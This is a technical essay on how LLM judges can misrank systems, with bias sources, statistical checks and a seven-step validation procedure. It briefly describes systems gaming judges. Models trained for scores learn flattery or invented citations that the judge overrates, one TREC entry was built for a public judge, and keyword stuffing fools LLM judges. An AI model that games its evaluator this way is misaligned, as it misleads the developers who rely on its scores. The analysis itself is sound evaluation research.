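A judge that doesn't know the right answer must grade on something else, such as fluency, confidence or resemblance to the answer it would have given. Resemblance is the most dangerous of these for a ranking. In an invented example, the judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. System A gets the same 70 right and makes the same mistakes as the judge on the other 30. System B gets those 70 right and 15 of the other 30, and its 15 mistakes differ from the judge's. If the judge accepts only the answers that match its own, A scores 100 percent and B scores 70 percent, although B is right 85 times and A only 70.

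Few judges are that rigid, but *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) shows that the weakness exists in practice. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers corrected the reference answers for 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They collected 1,200 answers from six models, and experts marked each answer right or wrong three times. Five of the six models then served as judges. In the comparison below, the judge saw one right and one wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The figures show agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

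| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, Phi 4 judged no better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly. Letting GPT-4o write its own reference improved its judging on questions it could answer correctly and worsened it on the rest, as one would expect from a judge that grades by resemblance to the reference. A correct reference restored most of the lost accuracy.

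The reference has to be correct, but a person need not write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges averaged a kappa of 0.61 with its expert-verified answers as references, 0.69 with human-written references, and 0.46 with no reference. References with a deliberate error lowered it to 0.21. Teams can easily use bad references without knowing it. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

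The judges marked answers one at a time, so these figures don't directly show a reversed ranking, but they do show a bias that could produce one. Each judge passed wrong answers more often when the answers were its own, which means its specificity was lower for its own system than for the others. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written itself.

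The main reason to discount the study is that its judges are old. Norman and colleagues also ran their 21 judges on JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31, GPT-5.4 had 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88. On MT-Bench, which records preferences, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were almost level, at 0.451 and 0.457, so a team that validated its judge there would have missed the improvement. Newer judges can answer more of the questions they grade, but people also use them on harder questions, including some for which nobody has an answer key.

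### Research proposals, and a score below chance

Judging which research is worth doing is one such task. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and reported strong confidence about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. Of 19 models, Claude Fable 5 agreed most often, at 60 percent, and the lowest-scoring model agreed about 41 percent of the time.

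In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the TASTE benchmark on newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). A judge whose true accuracy was below chance on this benchmark would favour the worse proposal more often than the better one.

On 92 pairs, a judge that guesses gets 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(92 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 4.8. It gets 36 or fewer right about 2.4 percent of the time, and 37 or fewer about 4 percent. The usual two-sided 5 percent standard allows 2.5 percent in each direction, so a judge has to score about 39 percent (36 right) or lower to count as worse than chance. A score of 41 or 45 percent is too high to meet that standard.

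Two features of the benchmark lower that threshold. The 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so a judge that misjudges one proposal can get several pairs wrong. If the 92 pairs carried only as much information as 46 independent ones, the threshold would be near 36 percent. The two rounds also tested 22 models. If all of them were guessing and their errors were independent, there would be roughly a 40 percent chance that at least one scored 39 percent or lower. However, Baig and colleagues average each model's accuracy over both orders of every pair and two versions of the instructions, which makes the scores a little less noisy and so raises the threshold slightly. Fable 5's 60 percent is at the top of the range that guessing could produce, so it too is weak evidence of skill.

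The stronger evidence of a systematic error is that the models rewarded proposals for how well they answered the question that prompted them, although both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models' explanations suggested that fit to the question had driven 42 percent of their predictions, compared with 5 percent when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. That is only about three more correct predictions, because there were 18 such pairs, but a team can test for this specific mechanism. A system that restates the user's question more faithfully would score higher with this judge without having better ideas.

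The labels may also be unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, and argued that neither could form a considered opinion under those conditions. The estimate fits the study's schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, scoring 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest.

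A model that judges proposals poorly may still be good at research. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a sequence of machine-learning experiments, learning from each result, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with 2.3 times less compute, though the 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A judge that reads a proposal once gets no such feedback, so a model's skill at research doesn't show that it can rank other people's proposals.

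### Selection by the judge

The sources of bias described so far exist before anyone looks at a score. When a team chooses a system because it scored well, that selection biases the system's score, even if the judge initially had no bias for or against the system.

Write the score of an answer as S = Y + e, with e the judge's error. A team generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest S. An answer can reach the top by having a high Y, a high e or a bit of both, so the winner's e is above average as well as its Y. If both are normally distributed and independent, the share of the winner's extra score that reflects real quality is

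Var(Y) / [Var(Y) + Var(e)]

With equal variances the share is one half, so the winner beats a random answer by only half as much as its score suggests. Adding candidates increases both halves of the winner's score advantage, so under these assumptions the true outcome keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

The outcome falls only if the highest-scoring answers are bad. Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw, such as flattery or an invented citation, that always earns it the judge's top score, and that its true outcome is one standard deviation below average. For the other 99 percent, quality and error have equal variances, as before.

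| Candidates per question | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Mean outcome of the winner, no flawed answers | Mean outcome of the winner, with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.77 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.29 | −1.00 |

Outcomes are measured in standard deviations above the average ordinary answer. With ten candidates, the judge picks clearly better answers than random selection would. With 100 it does no better than random, and with 1,000 it picks a bad answer nearly every time. Yet a validation sample of 100 ordinary outputs would have a 37 percent chance of containing no flawed answers.

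Training a model for high scores does the same thing with far more pressure, because the model can learn to produce the flaw on purpose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton charted the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let one large reward model (a model trained to score answers) stand in for human raters, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected answers by the smaller models' scores. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed

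R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from where they started, and α and β depend on the imitator. R climbs until d reaches α/(2β) and then declines. For the best of n answers the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only doubles d. Training by reinforcement learning can move much further. Their raters were simulated, so the curve shows the shape to look for and says little about where any current judge peaks.

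A judge can rank two systems in the wrong order even when tuning to that judge has improved true quality. Suppose a team tries 50 variants of a prompt. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's bias for or against each has a standard deviation of 2 points, because rewording changes style more than substance. On average, the top-scoring variant will score 5 points above a typical one, but only 1 of those points is a real improvement. Suppose also that a competitor's system, which nobody tuned to this judge, is truly 3 points better than the typical variant. The judge will score the team's variant 2 points above the competitor's system, although it is really 2 points worse.

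Balog and colleagues describe a 2024 TREC search track that made public how its automatic judge worked. One entry, built with the judge in mind, ranked 5th under the judge but 28th under human assessors. Balog and colleagues also cite work in which most of the language models tested could be led to accept irrelevant documents by fairly crude stuffing with query words. Anyone who knows the judge and its instructions can write for the judge instead of the user. An honest developer who tries many variants and keeps the highest scorer may do the same unintentionally.

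Selecting answers by judge score also makes the judge worse at ranking those that remain. If scores correlate at 0.70 with quality over all answers, and both are normally distributed, the correlation within the top-scoring tenth is only about 0.37, because selection has already removed most of the differences the judge can detect. This may partly explain the results on research proposals. Baig and colleagues generated 80 drafts for each question and used Claude Opus 4.6 graders to help cut them to three, so language models tested on the benchmark have to find differences that remain after another language model's filtering. A team has the same problem if it filters its outputs with a judge and then ranks the remaining ones with the same or a similar judge.

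### Comparisons in which to expect a reversal

None of these biases is large enough to reverse every comparison. When the true gap is small, the following are the ones to distrust:

- The judge's own model, or a close relative, competes with a system from another family.
- One system is better than the judge at the task, and the judge has no verified reference answer.
- A team chose or trained one system for its scores from this judge, and nobody tuned the other that way.
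- One system picks its outputs with a model similar to the judge, while the other picks them with human labels or some quite different method.
- The grading instructions reward thoroughness or fit to the question, and one system writes at much greater length or echoes the question more closely.
- One system's answer always appears first.

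## Splitting the correlation within prompts, between prompts and by score range

A team that has labelled answers from several systems to the same prompts can run a first check without collecting new data. The check splits the pooled correlation into agreement about which prompts went well and agreement about which answer to a given prompt is better. Only the second helps compare systems that answered the same prompts.

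Write X for the prompt. The law of total covariance states that

Cov(S, Y) = Cov(E[S | X], E[Y | X]) + E[Cov(S, Y | X)]

E[S | X] is the average judge score over the answers to prompt X, and E[Y | X] is their average outcome. The first term is large when prompts with higher average scores also tend to have better average outcomes. The second term measures how score and outcome vary together among answers to the same prompt. The *within-prompt correlation* is the correlation between scores and outcomes after subtracting each prompt's average score and average outcome.

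In the six-row table, this gives:

| | Between prompts | Within prompts | All six rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 4.95 | −0.04 | 4.91 |
| Correlation | above 0.99 | −0.96 | 0.98 |

The within-prompt covariance has the wrong sign, but it is less than a hundredth the size of the between-prompt covariance, so it barely changes the total.

When two systems each answer every prompt once, the within-prompt part splits again. Let D_S be B's score minus A's on a prompt, and D_Y the same difference in outcome. The within-prompt covariance equals

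¼ × [mean(D_S) × mean(D_Y) + Cov(D_S, D_Y)]

The product of the two means is negative exactly when the judge puts the system averages in the wrong order. In the six-row table, the means are 3 and −0.053 and the other term is zero, so the reversal accounts for all of the −0.04.

Usually Cov(D_S, D_Y) is positive and much larger than the product of the mean gaps, because even a biased judge tends to give a lower score when one system answers a particular prompt badly. Take the earlier example with a pooled correlation of 0.87, where B is worse by 0.2 and scores higher by 0.3. If its prompts are all equally hard and the two systems' answers vary independently, the product is −0.06, Cov(D_S, D_Y) is 2, and the within-prompt correlation is 0.84. A negative within-prompt correlation is therefore a clear warning, but a positive one doesn't rule out an inversion, so the team also has to compare the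 two mean gaps directly.

### A benchmark where most of the agreement was about prompts

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applied the split to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four fairly similar answers: two from the same Llama 3.3 70B system, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100.

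| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers to one prompt with identical scores | 66.5% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, when neither scores nor labels tied | 67.6% |
| Prompts on which the judge picked the best of the four | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 21.0% |

The possible gain is the difference between always picking the answer with the highest label and picking at random. If scores and labels were normally distributed and never tied, picking by score would capture a share of that gain equal to the within-prompt correlation, or 27 percent. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties.

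Differences between prompts make up 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. With those shares, the pooled correlation splits as

r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term is 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 is agreement about prompts, which doesn't help choose among four answers to one prompt.

The within-prompt correlation is weak but positive, with a 95 percent interval from 0.23 to 0.30. This is not inversion, and choosing by score still beats choosing at random. A ranking of systems averages over thousands of prompts, so even a weak signal can be enough if the judge has no system-dependent bias. Landesberg therefore treats pooled measures as often adequate for ranking systems, but lists judge bias as the main risk. This overrates the pooled correlation, which can hardly detect that bias.

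### Who produced the labels

Landesberg uses the reference labels stored with the dataset and does not name their source. The prompts and the five systems (the four answers above plus a deliberately bad system) match those in the benchmark that Landesberg and Narayan built, which uses GPT-5 scores as labels. So the labels here are apparently also GPT-5 scores, not human votes, even though the prompts come from Chatbot Arena. Landesberg reports that the judge is the same version of GPT-5. If so, the 0.47 measures how well GPT-5 repeats its own scores.

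Several details suggest that the judge was really GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model. Landesberg and Narayan used it as their judge, and Landesberg's project page for the software gives the same pairing of judge and labels. The 2026 study reports a judge temperature of 0, a setting that Landesberg and Narayan had found unavailable for GPT-5. In a small test on 40 prompts in its appendix, GPT-5 captured 79.8 percent of the possible gain, far above the 21.0 percent in the main result. And when Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2, the pooled and within-prompt correlations were 0.49 and 0.29, almost the same as in the main result. (It captured only 2 percent of the gain there, so the match is imperfect.)

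Whichever model it was, the study measures how closely a judge agrees with GPT-5 about which answer is better, and GPT-5 may be wrong. Shared biases would make the agreement too high, while noise in the labels would make it too low. The noise would matter more within prompts, because averaging four answers removes some of it from the prompt averages.

The same caution applies to five other judges that Landesberg ran on 500 of the prompts:

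| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its kinship with the model that wrote the labels. Still, the within-prompt figure is lower for every judge.

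The cleanest evidence comes from a smaller test on 512 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each, all labeled correct or incorrect. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30. These correlations are closer in this test because 70 percent of the variance in correctness lies within problems. The prompts and systems in the sample, as well as the judge, therefore affect how much a pooled correlation overstates the judge's performance.

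### Ties, and asking for a direct comparison

Landesberg's judge used only about 20 different scores, but the ties probably come more from its giving most answers the same few scores. In Landesberg's simulation, moving from a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered the share of the gain captured only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined a public sample of the Landesberg and Narayan data and found that 61 percent of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85.

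One remedy is to show the judge both answers and ask which is better. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the labels differed, the judge almost always picked a winner when it compared the answers directly, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. This suggests the judge could tell the answers apart even though it had given them the same score.

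The doubt about the judge's identity matters more here than anywhere else in the study. Landesberg says GPT-5 both scored the responses and compared them. If the stored scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the new comparisons from GPT-5, the improvement combines the effect of direct comparison with that of a stronger judge, which also wrote the labels. In two smaller tests of choosing the best of four, the same model clearly did both the scoring and the comparing, and direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2 percent of the gain with separate scores and 12.3 percent when it compared every pair. GPT-5 captured 79.8 and 68.6 percent. Comparing every pair also used about twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, so they don't settle the question either.

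*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that, for a fixed number of judge calls, scoring responses separately ranked systems slightly better than comparing them directly when the judge was strong, but considerably worse when it was weak. A team should try both methods on its own labelled prompts.

### Estimating how often one system wins

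Sood proposes a compromise that can reuse a team's existing scores to estimate the share of prompts on which one system beats the other, counting ties as half. For each prompt, the team subtracts one answer's score from the other's. It then uses a small set of labelled pairs to learn how often an answer that leads by a given amount also has the higher label, and averages those probabilities over all prompts. Sood argues that a gap between 0.81 and 0.86 is hard to interpret by itself, and that a judge may order answers well even if it measures them badly.

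A simpler rule, which needs no labels, is to count only which answer scored higher on each prompt. With the earlier judge whose scale was stretched at the top, each system won one prompt, so this rule would have given a draw, whereas the average scores gave the wrong winner. But the rule counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so A gets no extra credit for its much better answer on the hard prompt. It also doesn't help with the six-row table, where B wins all three prompts.

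Sood's evidence for judges as comparators is limited because no two answers were to the same prompt. Across 480 labelled answers from one system, the correlation between score and label was 0.39, but when two answers had different scores, the higher-scored one had the higher label 73.6 percent of the time. The 73.6 percent therefore measures agreement about which prompts the system handled well, and the pooled correlation has the same weakness.

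The sample also has 49 same-prompt comparisons between that system and three others. The judge gave different scores in 26 of them and was right in 22, or 84.6 percent. By opponent, they divide as follows:

| Opponent | Comparisons | Not tied | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, run again | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model, different system prompt | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Deliberately bad system | 20 | 18 | 18 |

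Against the two close competitors, the judge was right four times out of eight. Sood interprets the many ties as appropriate hesitation, which is fair for the first row because those two systems are the same. But the 84.6 percent figure depends on the judge spotting deliberately bad answers.

In the middle row, the judge scored the original system 0.007 higher on average, while the labels put it 0.087 lower. A judge can therefore be right on most of the prompts where it prefers one system and still rank the two systems wrongly on average. This isn't evidence of inversion, because there are only 15 prompts and the judge gap is so small.

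### Plotting the outcome against the score

A single correlation can also hide a range of scores in which higher-scored answers are worse. Grouping the labelled outputs by judge score and plotting the average label in each group, with a separate line for each system, can reveal such a range. Groups of equal size work well if the scores are spread out. But if 61 percent of the scores are 0.85, as in Sood's sample, five of ten equal groups would contain only that score, so giving each common score its own group works better.

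If every system's line falls over the same score range, the judge misjudges answers in that range. If the line falls only when the systems are pooled, the fall comes from mixing them. If both systems' lines rise but one lies below the other, the same score predicts a worse outcome for the lower system. In the six-row table, A's line passes through an outcome of about 0.74 at a score of 73, while B's answer with that score has an outcome of only 0.64.

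When a judge is noisy, a high score is partly luck, and more so for the weaker system, so that system's line will lie somewhat below the other even if the judge is unbiased. The gap between the lines is therefore a reason to compare the systems' average scores and labels, but by itself it does not establish bias.

Small dips are usually noise. In Sood's sample the labels have a standard deviation of 0.227, so an average over 50 outputs has a standard error of 0.03. A drop from one group to the next must therefore reach about 0.09 to be two standard errors from zero. Ten groups give nine comparisons in which a drop that large could appear by chance, so a team should confirm any dip on new labels.

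The plot should show the raw averages, because many calibration methods fit a curve that can only rise. Landesberg and Narayan illustrate how such a curve misses a range where the averages fall. They also suggest checking a fitted curve's errors separately in each tenth of the score range, because errors at one end can cancel errors at the other.

### Very bad systems make a judge look good

Landesberg left the benchmark's deliberately bad system out of the main results. Adding it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four answers. Subtracting prompt averages does not remove this effect, because the bad answer is easy to reject on every prompt. Balog and colleagues warn that in search evaluation, too, adding more systems of varied quality can inflate the agreement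 between two rankings while the judge still cannot separate the best systems.

Machine translation researchers had this problem with the automatic metrics they used before language-model judges. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined a 2019 competition in which people had rated every translation system, and recomputed each metric's correlation with the human ratings after removing outlying systems. The metrics included BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and YiSi-2, which compares the meaning of the translation with that of the source text.

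| Languages and metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German, BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–Kazakh, BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English–Russian, YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English, BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Nearly all of YiSi-2's apparent skill came from two of the 22 English–German systems. In the last two rows, the metric overrated a poor system, which lowered the correlation. Dropping that system hides a real error, so a team should report the correlation with and without it.

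To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues use a rule that the outliers themselves cannot distort much. For a system with average human rating s, compute

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median of |s − median|)

and flag the system if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. With ratings of 0.30, 0.70, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.77, the first system has a z of about −12 and no other exceeds 1.1 in size. The rule uses only the human ratings, since a system that looks odd only when ratings and metric scores are plotted together may be one the metric has misjudged.

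### Close competitors

Removing outliers still leaves pairs of systems that are easy to order. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that the standard test rewards metrics for ordering these easy pairs, and proposes testing them on pairs as close as the ones researchers compare in practice.

Correlations tend to drop among systems of similar quality. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) recomputed them for only the best few systems and found that on two datasets they fell as the group shrank, eventually turning negative, while on another dataset several metrics improved. The narrow range of quality is a better explanation for the drops than a particular failure of metrics on good systems. *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* (2020) found that summarisation metrics agreed with one another over the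 full range of scores but disagreed within the low, middle and high ranges taken separately.

Suppose a judge's system averages correlate at 0.90 with the true averages. If the true averages were spread a quarter as widely and the judge's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to 0.46. The judge would be no worse, but the systems would be harder to tell apart.

Correlations within small groups are also very unstable, and a group of four systems is too small to support any conclusion. Among the German–English systems that Mathur and colleagues studied, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth.

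Gao and colleagues handle both problems by counting pairs. They keep only pairs of systems whose human ratings differ by less than a chosen amount, and drop any pair whose 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, since people cannot tell those systems apart either. They then compute Kendall's tau over the remaining pairs.

Automatic rankings whose overall rank correlations with Chatbot Arena were above 0.90 did much worse on these close pairs. Gao and colleagues also found that the judges most accurate on single comparisons were not always the best at ranking systems, so a team has to test the ranking itself.

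### The procedure

1. Gather labelled answers from every system under comparison to the same prompts, and find out who or what produced the labels. If it was the judge or a close relative, good results in the steps below count for little.
2. Flag outlying systems by their average labels, and run the remaining steps with and without them.
3. Compute the pooled and within-prompt correlations, resampling whole prompts to get a confidence interval. If the within-prompt figure is much lower, stop citing the pooled one. A figure near zero means the judge can hardly tell answers to the same prompt apart, and a clearly negative one means it prefers the worse answers.
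4. Count ties between answers to the same prompt. If there are many, test direct comparison, showing each pair in both orders.
5. For each pair of systems, compute the average gap in score and the average gap in label over the prompts they share, with standard errors. If the gaps have opposite signs and both are clearly different from zero, the judge has reversed that pair. If the label gap is too uncertain to have a clear sign, the data cannot show whether the judge is right.
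6. Plot the average label against the score for each system. A confirmed falling stretch means the team should not pick individual answers by their scores in that range.
7. Recompute the agreement over close pairs that the labels can still separate. This figure is the relevant one if the next decision is between similar systems.

Passing all seven steps doesn't validate the judge for a system with no labels. Next month's prompt edit, for example, may change the feature the judge overrates. The procedure also can't detect labels that measure the wrong thing.

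It is also least informative for the closest comparisons. Suppose the label gap between two systems varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.16. A team then needs about 256 prompts with labels for both systems to put a true gap of 0.02 two standard errors from zero. With those labels, it can rank the two systems without the judge.

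## Comparing the judge's ranking with rankings by people and by other judges

Teams that have no labels for their own systems often use an existing human ranking of other systems, such as the public Chatbot Arena leaderboard. They have the judge rank those systems too, compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings, and trust the judge with new systems if tau is high. Teams without a human ranking may compare the judge's ranking with a second judge's.

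### Why an inaccurate judge can rank well

A judge can be accurate on individual comparisons and still rank two systems in the wrong order, or be less accurate and rank them correctly, which is a good reason to test whole rankings. Suppose system A gives a better answer than system B on 60 of every 100 prompts. One judge picks the worse answer 35 percent of the time, whichever system wrote it. It wrongly picks B on 21 of the 60 prompts where A was better and A on 14 of the 40 where B was better, so A wins 53 to 47. A second judge picks the worse answer on only 12 of the 100 prompts, but always in B's favour, so A loses 48 to 52. The first judge's errors partly cancel out, so it usually ranks the systems correctly if there are enough prompts. It puts A first about 91 percent of the time with 500 prompts, and more than 99 percent of the time with 2,000.

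In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) scored 63 systems' answers to 500 prompts with 48 judge set-ups to test how well the judges rank systems. Eight set-ups were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each used in four ways: giving a number from 0 to 100, giving a grade from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", answering yes or no to whether the response is good, and comparing the response with one from an early GPT-4. Qwen2.5 72B giving verbal grades had the highest tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking, at 0.83. Over the 59 systems that people had also rated, this means that the judge and the people order roughly 145 of 1,711 pairs differently.

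The judges that did best on RewardBench, which tests single comparisons, were not always the best at ranking. Gera and colleagues note that the two tests used different instructions and that some reward models may have been tuned to RewardBench. The way they asked for a judgment mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Their best figures probably overstate slightly how well the judges rank, because they chose the best judgment and averaging methods for each model using the same human ranking that they tested it against.

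Gera and colleagues also measured system-dependent bias, the average difference between the win rate a judge gives a system and the win rate people give it. Many judges exaggerate people's preferences. When people prefer one system about 80 percent of the time, for example, Llama 3.1 405B tends to prefer it more than 90 percent of the time. Exaggeration alone doesn't change the order of the systems, so they corrected for it. Judges whose remaining bias varied more between systems tended to rank the systems less well, with a correlation of −0.56.

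Most judges shared some of these biases. Most overrated Athene-70B, often by enough to rank it first. They also tended to underrate GPT-4-0613, which people ranked 27th and the judges gave a median rank of 38th. If a team had checked one of these judges against another, the second would often have made the same mistake.

Gera and colleagues did not have the conversations behind the human ranking, so their judges read answers to different prompts. That difference may explain some of the disagreement between the judges' rankings and the human one.

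### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim avoided this problem in the experiment described earlier, because their five judges read the same 4,000 pairs of answers that people had voted on. The answers came from nine systems, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Han and Kim had predicted that the median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Tau with the human ranking | Pairs in the opposite order (of 36) | Conclusions that matched the voters' |
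|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Nine systems make 36 pairs, and two rankings order 36 × (1 − τ)/2 of them differently. A random ranking would reverse 18 pairs on average, so Luna, which reversed 15, did hardly better than chance. The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out votes for a tie, so every tie a judge declares counts as a disagreement. One judge with a kappa of only 0.30 still reached a tau of 0.89, which is expected if most of its errors cancel out.

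The last column covers the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, meaning that one side's win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent. Han and Kim counted a judge as reaching a conclusion when its own win rate met the same standard. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs, and seven of those conclusions were the opposite of the voters'. A judge that beats chance and makes only random errors would reach the opposite conclusion from the voters on at most 2.5 percent of pairs, or fewer than one of the 23. Most of those seven are therefore real inversions by the voters' standard.

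Han and Kim simulated judges that agreed with voters as often as the real judges did but made their errors at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that random errors could produce, so tau alone could not show that the real judges' errors were systematic.

With a win scored as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the judge Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did. Voters had ranked Anthropic's three systems in the last three places. Half of the 36 pairs compared one of these systems with another company's, so this bias alone could account for most of Luna's reversals.

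Haiku and Flash-Lite scored Anthropic's systems about 0.1 lower than voters did, and Google's and OpenAI's 0.10 to 0.16 higher. Google's and OpenAI's systems held the top four places, so these differences mostly widened existing gaps. They may be the harmless exaggeration that Gera and colleagues found, or a real bias that happened to match the voters' order. A tau of 0.89 on these nine systems is consistent with both explanations, but if the bias is real, both judges would underrate an Anthropic system that deserved to come first.

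Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor result. The study also used only one set of judging instructions. Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, and they say the reason was logistical.

### What a second judge adds

Without human labels, a team may rerun its comparison with a judge from another company and keep only the conclusions on which both agree. Han and Kim tested this on the same 23 pairs with the three cheaper judges:

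| Source of the conclusion | Matches the voters | Opposite to the voters | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Luna alone | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Luna and Haiku agree | 7 | 1 | 15 |
| Luna and Flash-Lite agree | 7 | 1 | 15 |

On average, requiring agreement raised the share of correct conclusions from 0.80 to 0.90, but all of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Checking Luna's conclusions against a second judge would drop six of its seven wrong ones and keep all the right ones. Using Luna to check Haiku's conclusions would drop 15 right ones and keep the only wrong one. Combining Haiku with Flash-Lite would change nothing, because both were wrong about the same pair.

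A team without labels cannot tell from any single conclusion which of these situations it is in. The overall rate of agreement is a better clue. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, while Haiku and Luna agreed on only eight. A rate that low suggests that at least one judge is unreliable for the task, but it doesn't show which one.

Some disagreement between judges is only noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. The two judges agreed on 76 percent of the tasks (kappa 0.51). The models are old and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so a typical evaluation may be steadier. Taking the majority of 11 runs recovered the 50-run verdict about 95 percent of the time. Repetition would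 not have helped Flash-Lite. It gave the same verdict all three times on every comparison that Han and Kim repeated, and still reached one wrong conclusion.

High agreement is harder to interpret, because judges can share errors. Shared errors make judges agree more often, but they also make that agreement weaker evidence that the judges are right. Suppose two judges each order 20 percent of pairs wrongly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of pairs and are right on 94 percent of those. If they share half their errors, they agree on 80 percent of pairs and are right on 87.5 percent of those. If they share all their errors, they always agree and are right only 80 percent of the time.

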